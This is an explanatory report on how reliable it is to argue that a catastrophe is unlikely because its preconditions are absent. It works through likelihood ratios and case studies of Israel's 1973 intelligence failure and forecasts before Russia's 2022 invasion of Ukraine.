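# How reliable is arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely because its historical preconditions are absent?

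## The argument and how to test it

The argument from absent preconditions is a common way of judging the risk of a rare disaster, such as a war, a financial crisis or a pandemic. Someone using it identifies a condition that preceded earlier disasters of the same kind, finds it missing today, and concludes that another disaster is unlikely. Intelligence officers have reasoned this way about invasions, economists have done so about currency crises, and people now do so about artificial intelligence. The reasoning is sometimes sound, since a house with no gas supply will not have a gas explosion, but it has also failed badly and in public.

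A precondition is a state of affairs that came before past catastrophes of a kind, and that people think the next one needs or would at least be helped along by. Write K for the kind of catastrophe and C for the condition, and the argument runs:

1. Past catastrophes of kind K had condition C.
2. C is absent now.
3. Therefore K is unlikely.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if C is more common before catastrophes than in ordinary times and the next catastrophe depends on C about as much as the earlier ones did. People rarely state these two assumptions.

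*Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) lists rules of thumb that can mislead insurers, and one of them is close to this argument. Woo calls it "contingent necessity". Event B has always preceded event A, so people rely on B for warning. For example, officials may believe that tremors would precede any major eruption, early enough for an evacuation, and so assume that a volcano without tremors is safe. But depending on other conditions inside and around it, a volcano may be in any of four states: it will erupt only if there are tremors, only if there are none, in either case, or not at all. The absence of tremors indicates safety only if the volcano is seldom in a state where it can erupt without them, and an earthquake elsewhere in the region, a landslide or a change in the weather can switch it from one state to another.

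### Three things a precondition can be

How much comfort the absence of C gives depends on what C is.

A precondition C may be a necessary condition, meaning that the catastrophe cannot happen by any route without it. In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, Dul (2026) recalls being asked whether coffee was a necessary condition for writing the book. Dul replied that "it only helps", whereas without focus, time and perseverance there would have been no book. If C is necessary in this sense, the risk is zero when C is absent. This is a very strong claim because it covers every pathway (every chain of causes that ends in the catastrophe), including those nobody has thought of. A single catastrophe without C would refute it. Proving it requires a reason why the catastrophe could not happen without C, even if C was present in a hundred past cases.

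C may instead be a condition only of the pathways seen so far. In December 2005 a gauge failed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain, a storage tank overflowed, and the resulting cloud of vapour exploded. Sound gauges would not rule out another such accident because, as Woo points out, a cyber attack could also stop a sound gauge from working. The faulty gauge was therefore a feature of one pathway to the explosion, and a cyber attack would be a novel pathway, meaning one not seen in the past cases. The historical record looks the same whether C is necessary or has merely been part of every pathway so far.

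People are also poor at noticing which routes a list omits. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the things that could go wrong with a system and left some causes out. Even experienced mechanics were quite insensitive to the gaps.

Or C may be a mere correlate, which tends to accompany catastrophes without causing them. Its absence can still be evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, just as a steady barometer is a decent reason to expect fair weather even though a falling one does not cause storms. But this evidence is fragile, because the correlation may stop holding without anyone noticing.

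A claim that C only raises the chance of a catastrophe needs a different test from a claim that C is necessary for one. Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) shows this with the theory that foreign military threats lead to social revolutions. Threats may make revolution more probable without always producing one, so a few contrary cases do not settle whether the theory is right. One has to compare how often revolutions occur with and without a foreign threat.

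### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Any estimate of a rare risk should start from the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, the rate was about 0.2% a year. Steinhardt argues that these figures are useful even though the modern world is very different, because starting from a base rate means people have to say exactly what is new and whether it resembles what drove the old disasters. That seems right, but deciding what to count still takes a lot of judgement.

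Counting near misses can raise the estimated risk of a catastrophe, as the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat shows. It began erupting in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital in 1997. The standard catalogue, published shortly before the eruption began, listed only one earlier eruption, in 1630, and left out three periods of unrest, in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s. Woo treats these as failed eruptions and multiplies their frequency by the chance that such unrest leads to a real one. This gives a risk of about 1% a year, higher than the long silence since 1630 would suggest.

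The next step is to adjust the base rate for what is known about the present. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how probable a piece of evidence is if the catastrophe is coming, divided by how probable it is if it is not. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 4% risk is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. When the evidence is the absence of C, the rule is

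odds after = odds before × P(C absent | catastrophe) / P(C absent | no catastrophe)

where P(C absent | catastrophe) stands for the probability that C is absent, given that a catastrophe is coming. A ratio below 1 lowers the risk. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves it where it was, and then the absence of C is irrelevant, however many past catastrophes had C.

Suppose a catastrophe strikes in 4% of years, and precondition C was present before 90% of past catastrophes and in 30% of quiet years. C was then absent before 10% of catastrophes and in 70% of quiet years, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 10/70, or one seventh. If C is absent this year, the odds of a catastrophe fall from 1:24 to 1:168. The risk drops from 4% to about 0.6%, so the argument from absent preconditions works very well on these figures.

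Now suppose that 40% of future catastrophes will happen through a pathway in which C plays no part. C will be absent in 70% of those, the same rate as in quiet years. Across all catastrophes, C is absent in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 70% = 34%. The likelihood ratio rises from one seventh to almost one half, and the risk when C is absent is about 2.0%, more than three times as high as before.

That calculation keeps the total number of catastrophes fixed, so it assumes that catastrophes from the new pathway replace some from the old one. The new pathway may well add to the total instead. If the old pathway still produces catastrophes in 4% of years and the new one accounts for 40% of the enlarged total, the base rate rises to 6.7% and the risk when C is absent rises to about 3.4%.

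| | Catastrophes | Catastrophes without C | Quiet years without C | Risk when C is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pathway only | 400 | 40 | 6,720 | 0.6% |
| New pathway takes 40% of the same total | 400 | 136 | 6,720 | 2.0% |
| New pathway comes on top | 667 | 227 | 6,533 | 3.4% |

In the middle row, 112 of the 136 catastrophes without C come by the new pathway, so better knowledge of C would hardly help. Even if C were strictly necessary on the old pathway, the risk would only fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. The argument still has some value in every row, and in the last two the absence of C roughly halves the risk, but it would be a mistake to believe the 0.6% figure.

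The 40% is the weak point of the argument. Nobody can read that figure from the past cases, because by definition none of them took the new pathway. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022), a paper on how jurors should weigh evidence, makes the related point that whether a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio different from 1 depends on how a person's prior probabilities fit together. Two people can agree on every historical fact about C and still disagree, without either making an error, about how strongly its absence counts as evidence against a catastrophe.

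### Why a list of famous failures proves little

A collection of cases in which experts gave this kind of reassurance and disaster followed is easy to assemble, but it is close to useless as evidence of how reliable the argument is, because the cases are selected by outcome. It leaves out the times when an analyst said there would be no war that year and was right, which nobody holds an inquiry into.

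Most reassuring forecasts come true, but that also proves little about the reasoning behind them. If a certain kind of war breaks out in 4% of years, a forecaster who predicts "no war this year" every January will be right 96% of the time without knowing anything about current events. Scott Alexander satirized this in a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her advisers study the lava and occasionally get worried. Others secretly consult a rock with the message that the volcano is not erupting, and they win all the promotions until an eruption kills everyone. Alexander also warns that such advice can make people overconfident. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen, and then hears several experts agree, may move to 99.999%. If the experts were only repeating the base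 rate, they would have agreed whether or not the event was coming, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no reason to become more confident.

J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made this mistake in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that he issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and that 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

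Finley's figures do allow a proper test, since they include forecasts of "no tornado" as well as forecasts of tornadoes. Finley forecast "no tornado" 2,703 times and was right 2,680 times, or 99.1%. But there were tornadoes on 51 occasions, and Finley had forecast none on 23 of them, or 45%. Both percentages are correct, but either is misleading on its own. The likelihood ratio measures how much the forecast changed the risk. A forecast of "no tornado" came before 45% of tornadoes and 97% of non-tornadoes, a ratio of about 0.46, so it roughly halved an already small risk, from 1.8% to 0.9%.

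Selecting cases by outcome can also undermine the first premise. People usually identify preconditions by studying catastrophes, but studying only catastrophes gives the numerator, P(C absent | catastrophe), and not the denominator. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, writes that a researcher who does this collects "only half the information needed". Her main example concerns economic success rather than catastrophe. Scholars had noticed that governments tightly controlled labour in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico while those economies grew fast, and had concluded that repression helps growth. Geddes scored labour repression across developing countries on a four-point scale and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often.

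A condition that precedes most failures can even protect against them, which makes its absence a bad sign. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler (2021), in *Thinking Clearly with Data*, invent a school band that has lost 88 competitions, 80 of them after a week of extra rehearsals. A bandleader who looked only at the losses would take extra rehearsals for a precondition of failure and feel safer without them. But the band also held extra rehearsals before 300 of its 312 good performances. It did badly 21% of the time after extra rehearsals and 40% of the time without them.

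Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler make the same criticism of *This Time Is Different*, in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff drew warning signs from eight centuries of financial crises. The signs include heavy borrowing, bubbles in asset prices and large current account deficits (roughly, a country buying more from abroad than it sells). The United States had all of them in the late 1990s. Internet shares then collapsed, wiping out about $5 trillion, but no financial crisis followed. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler admit that one anecdote does not show the signs are useless. But if such signs are also present in most quiet years, their absence is much weaker evidence that no crisis is coming than a history of crises would suggest.

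Choosing only cases that ended in catastrophe is fine for testing whether C is necessary, because one catastrophe without C is enough to refute the claim. Famous failures can also show how people who knew the old pathways well missed a new one, but they cannot show how often that happens.

### What would be a fair test

One fair test would gather every occasion on which people made the argument about some kind of catastrophe, whatever happened next. Hardly anyone keeps such a list. Reassurances are also often vague, so a forecaster who called a war "unlikely" can claim to have been right whether or not it broke out.

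The practical alternative is an early-warning model, a statistical model that raises an alarm when measured preconditions cross a threshold. The full record of when it did and did not raise an alarm fills all four boxes, as Finley's did, including the box for missed events, which are catastrophes that occurred without an alarm. The test should be out-of-sample, using events that the model's builders did not use to build it. Otherwise they have chosen the preconditions to fit the same catastrophes that the model then "predicts".

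The record also has to be long. In the invented example, thirty consecutive years of reassurance would pass without a catastrophe 84% of the time if the yearly risk were 0.6%, and 55% of the time if it were 2.0%. One country's clean record over a generation is therefore only weak evidence about which risk is correct, so researchers pool many countries and decades.

The next chapters cover Israel's forecast before the 1973 war, forecasts about Ukraine in 2022, the financial crises of 1997 and 2008, and outbreaks of influenza, Ebola and COVID-19, then the records of early-warning models, the physics of atomic bombs and particle colliders, and finally claims about AI. The report includes the historical cases because forecasters gave their reasons before they knew the outcome, and the models because their records include years without a catastrophe. It includes the physics because it provides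 a sound version of the argument to compare with the claims about AI.

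## Israel's forecast before the 1973 war

In the autumn of 1973 Israel's military intelligence directorate judged a war with Egypt and Syria unlikely because Egypt still lacked weapons that Egyptian leaders had considered essential for one. On 6 October the two countries attacked together, while most of the Israeli army was at home. Minutes and estimates from the preceding year survive, so historians can trace how the directorate used this argument over many months, including months when its conclusion was correct.

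Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967, and both countries wanted their land back. Israelis call the directorate's view of when the two countries might go to war "the conception". Shai (2020), in *Golda Meir*, summarizes it as two claims: Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range warplanes that could strike Israel itself, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Some versions of the first claim also included missiles that could reach Israeli cities.

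The claim that Syria would fight only alongside Egypt was true, since Syria did not attack alone. But it was a reason to rule out a Syrian attack only if Egypt stayed out, so a mistake about Egypt made the forecast wrong on both fronts.

Analysts also reasoned in only one direction from the premise that Syria would not attack without Egypt. According to Cohen and Davis's *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, an essay on the American side of the failure, US analysts dismissed Syria's build-up on the Golan as defensive because they believed Egypt would not attack. The same premise also implies that if Syria was plainly preparing to fight, Egypt probably was too.

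A wrong forecast would be dangerous because about 80% of Israel's soldiers were reservists who needed time to reach the front. *Surprise Attack*, a study by an Israeli colonel (Chorev, 1996), reports that the war plans assumed more than 48 hours' warning and that the director of military intelligence had promised the generals enough time for an orderly call-up.

### A condition taken from the enemy's own plans

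Most arguments from absent preconditions infer the precondition from past disasters, but Israel also had a spy close to the man who would order the attack. Ashraf Marwan was the son-in-law of Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president until 1970, and became a protégé of Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. In 1969 he offered his services to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the intelligence failure, reports that he supplied minutes of Nasser's meetings in the Kremlin, a full list of Egypt's military units and the plans for crossing the Suez Canal, which had separated the two armies since 1967.

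Marwan reported that Sadat would not attack without Arab partners and a way to counter Israel's air superiority. To counter it, Sadat wanted long-range fighter-bombers to hit Israeli planes on their own airfields, and Soviet Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv and so deter Israel from bombing Cairo. This made military sense because Israel's air force had been central to its victory in 1967 and had raided deep inside Egypt during the War of Attrition that followed along the canal. The Israeli journalist Amir Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, calls the report an "intelligence gem". He writes that Israel only had to compare the weapons Sadat wanted with those the Soviet Union delivered.

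But the things a leader wants before going to war are not necessary conditions for war. Sadat needed the aircraft only for the kind of war he then had in mind, and he could drop the requirement by changing his mind, which aerial photographs would not show. The Israelis also read too much into the report, treating a condition for winning a war as a condition for fighting one. As Brookings describes it, they reasoned that their superiority would doom any Arab offensive, and concluded that the Arabs would not fight for years.

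### How Egypt did without the aircraft

The scholar Ofer Israeli writes that on 24 October 1972 Sadat told his generals to prepare an attack. Israel had refused to withdraw from Sinai on terms he could accept, and the United States had shown little interest in pressing it to do so. Sadat wanted to break the deadlock and draw in the superpowers, though he did not expect to win on the battlefield. He had once told Nasser that the whole situation would change "if we could recapture even four inches of Sinai territory".

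This smaller aim changed what Egypt needed. To reconquer Sinai, its army would have to advance across open desert under Israeli air attack, but it could take a strip along the canal while staying under the cover of surface-to-air missiles stationed nearby. Brookings reports that after April 1973 Marwan told the Mossad that Sadat now thought the missiles gave enough cover to cross the canal and advance about five miles.

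Sadat had wanted bombers to destroy Israeli planes on the ground, and the missiles partly filled that role because they could shoot the planes down over the crossing. Israel had already seen the missiles work. Oren notes that in the summer of 1970 Egypt's Soviet-made missiles frustrated Israel's American F-4 jets, and that this helped end the War of Attrition. Chorev adds that Israel knew about many of the weapons it met in 1973 but was surprised by how the Arab armies used them.

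Scud missiles gave Egypt part of the capability it still lacked. They could threaten Israeli cities if Israel bombed Egyptian ones, though they could not destroy the planes at an airfield. Brookings says a Scud brigade arrived in August 1973 with several dozen missiles able to reach Tel Aviv, while Oren says the missiles were in Egypt from early summer. Israeli analysts argued over whether the Scuds had arrived and who controlled them, and concluded that Egypt probably could not use them yet. Sadat mentioned the missiles publicly during the war to deter Israel from attacking Egyptian cities.

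Finally, an attack on two fronts would divide Israel's air force. On 21 August a Syrian delegation reached Alexandria by sea for two days of secret talks. The two sides agreed on a plan and tentatively chose early October for the attack.

The analysts had been watching for a particular kind of aircraft. If they had defined the condition by its purpose, such as "some way of protecting a crossing, and Egypt's cities, from Israel's air force", the missiles would have counted towards it. A condition this broad is harder to get around, but the drawback is that more things satisfy it, so it is absent less often.

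Even the narrow version of the condition may have been met. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), an article based on the minutes of Israeli government and staff meetings, argues that it was, citing Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft that reached Egypt in April 1973. Oren considers the Libyan planes too few and notes that Libya had lent them conditionally. The disagreement shows how hard it can be to tell whether a condition is absent when nobody has specified in advance what would meet it, in this case the number of planes.

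### Alarms that came to nothing

Before October 1973, the people who doubted that Egypt would attack kept being right. Sadat had proclaimed a "year of decision" and let it pass without a war. After a run of intelligence reports, the prime minister, Golda Meir, called her senior ministers and generals together on 1 December 1972. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, expected Egypt to renew the fighting early in 1973, probably with local shooting along the canal, but Egypt did not do so. The directorate estimated that the chance of Egypt trying to cross the canal that year was "close to zero".

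The most serious alarm came in April 1973, when Marwan sent the code word for imminent war. He told the head of the Mossad that Egypt would attack in mid-May and that Algerian and Libyan aircraft were on their way to support it. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, and his deputy Aryeh Shalev told the cabinet that the probability of war was very low. The army nevertheless called up some reservists and moved a few units forward in an alert known as Blue-White, but no attack came in May.

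Cohen and Davis say that Israel had mobilized "at considerable expense". The alert also made Zeira's judgment harder to question. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) recounts that insiders praised him as the one general who had kept his cool, and that neither Dayan nor the chief of staff, David Elazar, would readily challenge him afterwards.

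That was far too much credit for one correct forecast. Suppose, using invented figures, that a minister was 80% sure of the conception in April and thought the chance of war that spring was only 25% even if the conception was wrong. A quiet spring was then certain if the conception was right and 75% likely if it was wrong, so a quiet spring should have raised the minister's confidence from 80% to about 84%.

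Zeira may not deserve even that much credit. According to QOSHE, Sadat did intend to attack in May, but postponed because Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, wanted time to absorb new Soviet weapons. If so, the conception was already false when it produced its best-known correct forecast. The 2013 article disputes most of this story. It argues that neither Egypt and Syria nor the Israeli leadership thought war was imminent that spring, and that Israel called up reservists for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. On this view, the arrival of the aircraft alarmed the Israelis because it undermined the conception, and the government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. That instruction was nearly right about the date, but the leadership ignored it when the time came.

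The minutes are better evidence of what Israeli leaders believed in April than memoirs written after a disaster. They are less useful for determining what Sadat intended. Whatever his intentions, Egypt was closer to war at the end of the spring than at the start, because much of its artillery, bridging equipment and anti-aircraft missiles stayed near the canal after the exercise.

Calling up the reserves would not have settled who was right, either, because a warning that prevented the attack would have looked like another false alarm. Oren points out that if Israel had discovered the plan and mobilized, Sadat could have called off the attack, mocked the Israelis as panic-prone and waited for another chance.

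### The last three weeks

Chorev reports that on 17 September Zeira told the General Staff that Israel's air superiority meant the Arabs could not go to war for the moment. Eight days later King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv. He told Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack, and when she asked whether Egypt would join in, he answered, "I think they will cooperate." Zeira, Shalev and Dayan thought the warning vague and probably guesswork, though Dayan did send some tanks to the Golan. Zusia Keniezer, a Jordan specialist in the directorate, took it to mean war with both countries, and Shalev called him an alarmist.

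On 1 October, Egypt began what it announced as a week-long exercise on the canal. Very few of the soldiers taking part knew that it was cover for an invasion. When Israel later questioned 4,000 Egyptian prisoners, it found only one who had known on 3 October that war would begin on the 6th.

Meir met her advisers on 3 October. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. Shalev said Syria was building up its forces because it feared an Israeli attack, after Israel had shot down 13 Syrian jets in September. He said the Egyptian build-up was an exercise, and reminded Meir that the directorate had been right in May. She thanked him for calming her down.

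On 5 October Soviet transport planes began evacuating the families of Soviet advisers and diplomats from Egypt and Syria, which made little sense if Egypt was only holding an exercise. That day the directorate circulated a 43-paragraph review in which it listed many signs that the two armies were ready to attack, and conceded that the deployment on the canal seemed to point to an offensive. But as far as the directorate could judge, Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces, so it rated the chance that Egypt meant to fight as low. By then five of the directorate's six senior analysts of the two countries thought war certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals reading the review did not know this.

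The review gave enormous weight to the missing condition. Suppose such a build-up was twenty times as likely before a war as before an exercise. The absence of the aircraft could cancel that evidence only if it was at most one twentieth as likely before a war as before an exercise, so the analysts would have had to be at least 95% sure that Egypt would wait for the aircraft before attacking. Nothing they had could justify that much confidence, and Marwan's reports since the spring were evidence that Egypt would not wait.

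Marwan himself gave the last warning when he met the head of the Mossad in London late on 5 October. Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50 the next morning. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan put the chance of an attack that evening at 99%. Elazar wanted to call up the reserves on a large scale, while Dayan wanted to call up only some of them. Meir sided with Elazar but decided against a pre-emptive air strike, because Israel would need American help and could not risk looking like the aggressor. The attack came at about two in the afternoon, several hours earlier than expected. On the Golan, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel recovered and pushed both armies back, but 2,656 Israelis died.

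### Where the error lay

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. In April 1974, the commission's first findings traced the surprise to "doctrinaire adherence" to the conception. Kramer recounts in *The accountable leader from Golda to Bibi* that the commission put most of the blame on Elazar and Zeira. It found no fault with Meir or Dayan because it thought a minister could reasonably rely on military commanders' advice.

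The historian Uri Bar-Joseph also puts much of the responsibility on the intelligence chiefs, but for a different reason. According to The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment*, he says Marwan reported that Sadat would go to war with the weapons he had, and Zeira did not pass this on. If that is right, the conception failed less because its reasoning was faulty than because it was not updated. It rested on good information about Sadat's plans, but the people relying on it never received the better information that had replaced it.

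The Forward also reports that Dayan and Elazar were uneasy about the build-up but trusted a supposedly fail-safe alarm, taps on Arab communication lines that Israelis called the "special means". According to Brookings, Zeira chose on 1 October not to activate some of Israel's most sensitive listening systems. A tap that is switched off is silent before a war or an exercise alike, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either. Dayan and Elazar may still have counted the lack of an alarm as evidence against war.

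Oren thinks that the commission blamed the wrong belief. In his account, Israel's leaders stopped relying on the intelligence forecast about 36 hours before the war and began to work on the assumption that an attack was possible. They put the regular army on alert but did not call up the reserves, because they were sure that the regulars could hold the line. He therefore thinks the decisive error was that political and military leaders were overconfident about what would happen if Egypt attacked, which also made Meir's government slow to negotiate. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, an analysis of the last thirty hours, partly supports him. It reports that Elazar raised the alert despite Zeira's assessment, but that Elazar and Dayan both misjudged the risk that the regular army would struggle before the reserves arrived.

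How much to prepare for a war depends on how bad it would be to fight unprepared, as well as on how likely the war is. Even a 5% chance of war may justify calling up the reserves if the regular army would collapse without them. Israel's overconfidence about how the fighting would go made a small chance of war seem safe to ignore.

Both beliefs also depended on the air force. In April 1973, according to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), the air force commander assured Elazar that his planes could hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours. So Israel's leaders relied on the air force both to deter an attack and to contain one. Egypt's missiles weakened it in both roles, so if deterrence failed, containment was likely to fail too.

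Oren probably understates the importance of the intelligence forecast. It reassured Meir on 3 October, when there was still time to call up the reserves. Elazar later admitted, in JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*, that a call-up 24 or 48 hours earlier would have changed the war. But the forecast alone doesn't easily explain why Dayan still wanted only a partial mobilization on the last morning, even though a trusted spy had put the chance of war at 99%.

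British and American analysts, by comparison, understood what sort of war Sadat wanted. Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, used declassified files and interviews to challenge Henry Kissinger's explanation that Western officials could not grasp why anyone would start an unwinnable war. Two years before the attack, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee suggested that better air defences might let Sadat reopen limited fighting in the hope of pushing the United States to act. In March 1973 the British defence attaché in Cairo described an operation close to the one Egypt carried out, a crossing to a depth of about 12 kilometres meant to bring in the great powers and start negotiations.

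These analysts misjudged Egypt's military capability. The same attaché thought Egypt could not carry out any major operation successfully, and others wrote of the "bankruptcy" of its military capability. Rezk traces this partly to Egypt's defeat in 1967 and partly to prejudice. A 1971 CIA handbook, for example, described Arab soldiers as lacking the physical and cultural qualities for effective service. Cohen and Davis report that on the morning of the attack, the CIA listed the signs of war in a bulletin but still argued that starting one made little sense for Sadat.

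If Rezk is right, forecasters can identify a new path to war and still misjudge how likely it is. The British had described the limited crossing, but kept judging Egypt's army largely by whether it could beat Israel's. Egypt's army only needed to cross the canal and hold a narrow strip until the superpowers stepped in, which was much easier.

In July 1972 Sadat expelled some 15,000 Soviet military advisers, and American analysts concluded from their absence that he had postponed or even given up his military option. The advisers' support had looked like a precondition for war, but they had also restrained Egypt. Once they left, the Egyptians could make their own plans, and Rezk writes that rearmament on the scale Sadat wanted really began only then.

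## Forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south on 24 February 2022, with a force that several analysts had called too small for such an invasion. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and had backed separatists in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, ever since, so the question that winter was whether it would start a much larger war. The Center for Defense Strategies, a Ukrainian think tank, listed what Russia still lacked for a full-scale invasion. Much of the list was accurate, and the attack on Kyiv failed much as the think tank had said it would, but its forecast that a full-scale invasion was unlikely was wrong. Like Israel's analysts in 1973, it had assumed that an attacker would not attack without what it needed to win.

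### The build-up of spring 2021

People who doubted that Russia would invade had been right the year before, when a Russian troop buildup ended without an invasion. *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine's Border*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports estimates of more than 100,000 Russian troops along the border and in Crimea by the end of March 2021. US European Command raised its alert level to "potential imminent crisis". On 22 April, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, declared the exercises over and told the troops to return to their bases by 1 May.

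The withdrawal was only partial. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia orders troops back to base after massive military drills in Crimea* (2021) reported that Shoigu left heavy weapons at a firing range about 100 miles from Ukraine for another exercise later that year. FPRI's *Russia's Coercive Diplomacy* (2021) notes that two weeks after his announcement, US officials said only "a few thousand" troops had left and about 80,000 were still nearby. As in Egypt in 1973, the false alarm left the attacker closer to war than before. CSIS's *The Russian and Ukrainian Spring 2021 War Scare* (2021) warned that the worst case had not happened but still could.

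Russia moved large numbers of troops back to the border in October and November. A similar build-up had just ended peacefully, which was reasonable evidence against an invasion because it showed that Russia sometimes massed troops without invading. But the two build-ups were not quite alike. The Intercept (2022), citing current and former US officials, reports that Pentagon analysts thought the new one was much larger and more expensive than a bluff required.

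### What was missing in January

*How likely is large-scale war in Ukraine?*, the Center's analysis by Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and Pavliuchyk, used information up to 23 January 2022. It judged that an invasion to capture most or all of Ukraine was unlikely in the coming weeks or in 2022 as a whole. Russia had about 127,000 troops around Ukraine, no more than in April, and the authors thought it needed several hundred thousand. They saw no strategic reserves and no mobilisation. Russia had not set up and tested a wartime command system, and there was no sign that it had prepared field hospitals. They wrote that preparations for a large-scale invasion would have been "much more noticeable".

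This was a careful version of the argument from absent preconditions. The analysis based its conditions on what an operation of that size would consume, named signs that other people could check, and promised updates if the evidence changed. One of its forecasts was correct: it said a large-scale operation could not begin for at least two or three weeks, and the invasion began 32 days later. The analysis also urged Ukraine to prepare for war anyway by getting bridges ready for demolition, planning to block the northern roads to Kyiv and patrolling places where Russian forces might land.

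Their forecast for the whole year needed another argument, because Russia could bring in more troops. They argued that trying to hold large parts of Ukraine was a gamble with "no chance of a positive outcome", and that sanctions and isolation would make it political suicide. They concluded that Putin would not try it unless he and his team had lost the ability to think rationally. They expected cyberattacks, and thought that an escalation in the Donbas or a blockade of Ukraine's ports was more likely than a full invasion.

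The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how Russia had organised its units. In *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine*, Kagan, Clark and colleagues (2022) forecast on 27 January that Russia would not try to conquer all of Ukraine that winter. In the south, Russia had moved whole regiments and brigades, which had trained in large formations. In the north, facing Kyiv, it had assembled single battalions from many different parent units, and these had held few large exercises together. Nobody was forcing Putin to hurry, so Kagan and colleagues took the poor state of the northern force as a sign that he was more likely to attack in the south-east, though they noted that Russia still had time to fix it. They expected Russian troops to move openly into the occupied Donbas by mid-February, perhaps with air and missile strikes across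 the country, which would harm Russia less than an invasion and divide NATO more.

### The update of 12 February

Three weeks later, some of the missing conditions had appeared. The Center's update, *Can Ukraine really be invaded?* (Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2022), can be compared with the January list.

| Condition for a full-scale invasion | 23 January | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred thousand troops | About 127,000 | About 147,000 |
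| Strategic reserves and mobilisation | None seen | No significant steps |
| Working wartime command | Not set up or tested | Working in Russia and Belarus |
| Medical support | No sign of readiness | Units in place |

The authors nevertheless wrote that their general assessment had not changed. They conceded that Russia had enough troops, in theory, to attack Kyiv, but thought an attack "too risky". American officials had just warned of an invasion within days and named 16 February as a possible date. The authors read these warnings as an attempt to deter Putin by showing him that the West knew his plans. Their assessment rested on the belief that an invasion "would ultimately fail", in the wording of another English translation of the update, *How likely is Russia to invade Ukraine?* (2022).

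If the lack of a command system is evidence against an invasion, its arrival must be evidence for one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an invasion seemed 10% likely in January. Suppose also that Russia would have a working command and medical units in place by mid-February in 90% of cases where it meant to invade and 30% of cases where it was only exercising or bluffing. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing both in place would raise the odds of an invasion from 1:9 to 1:3, and the probability from 10% to 25%.

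This evidence would have been irrelevant only if an attack was impossible without the conditions still missing, however many others were met. But Russia attacked without several hundred thousand troops or a general mobilisation, so neither was necessary.

### Conditions for an attempt and conditions for success

To attempt an invasion, Russia needed enough troops to cross the border and an order from Putin. It had the troops by January. The other items on the Center's list were conditions for success, and they made an attempt less likely only if they affected Putin's decision. Written out in full, the argument was:

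1. A full-scale invasion cannot succeed without certain conditions.
2. Those conditions are missing, so an invasion would fail.
3. The Kremlin knows that it would fail.
4. The Kremlin will not start a war that it expects to lose.

Counting troops and hospitals supports the first two steps but is very weak evidence for the last two. Suppose an analyst was 95% sure that an invasion would fail, 80% sure that the Kremlin would realise this, and 90% sure that it would then hold back. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that Russia would hold back for this reason. In the other 32% of cases, Russia might still hold back for some other reason, but the argument gives no grounds to expect it. If the analyst had been certain that the invasion would fail, the 68% would have risen only to 72%, so even perfect military information would hardly have made the forecast more reliable.

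The lack of preparation was also weak evidence against an invasion. A leader who expects to win in days may not call up reserves and ready hospitals, as he would for a long war against a determined enemy. In an interview, CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), CIA director William Burns said Putin had planned a "lightning strike" from the Belarusian border to take Kyiv within days, and wanted to seize the airport at Hostomel, just outside the city, to fly in more troops. Reserves are nearly as likely to be missing before an attack of this kind as before a bluff, so their absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

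The Center had considered this pathway in its February update, where it discussed airborne troops seizing airports and bridges around Kyiv and said that Ukrainian forces could neutralise them. The Center saw roughly how the attack might go, but dismissed the possibility because it thought the attack would fail.

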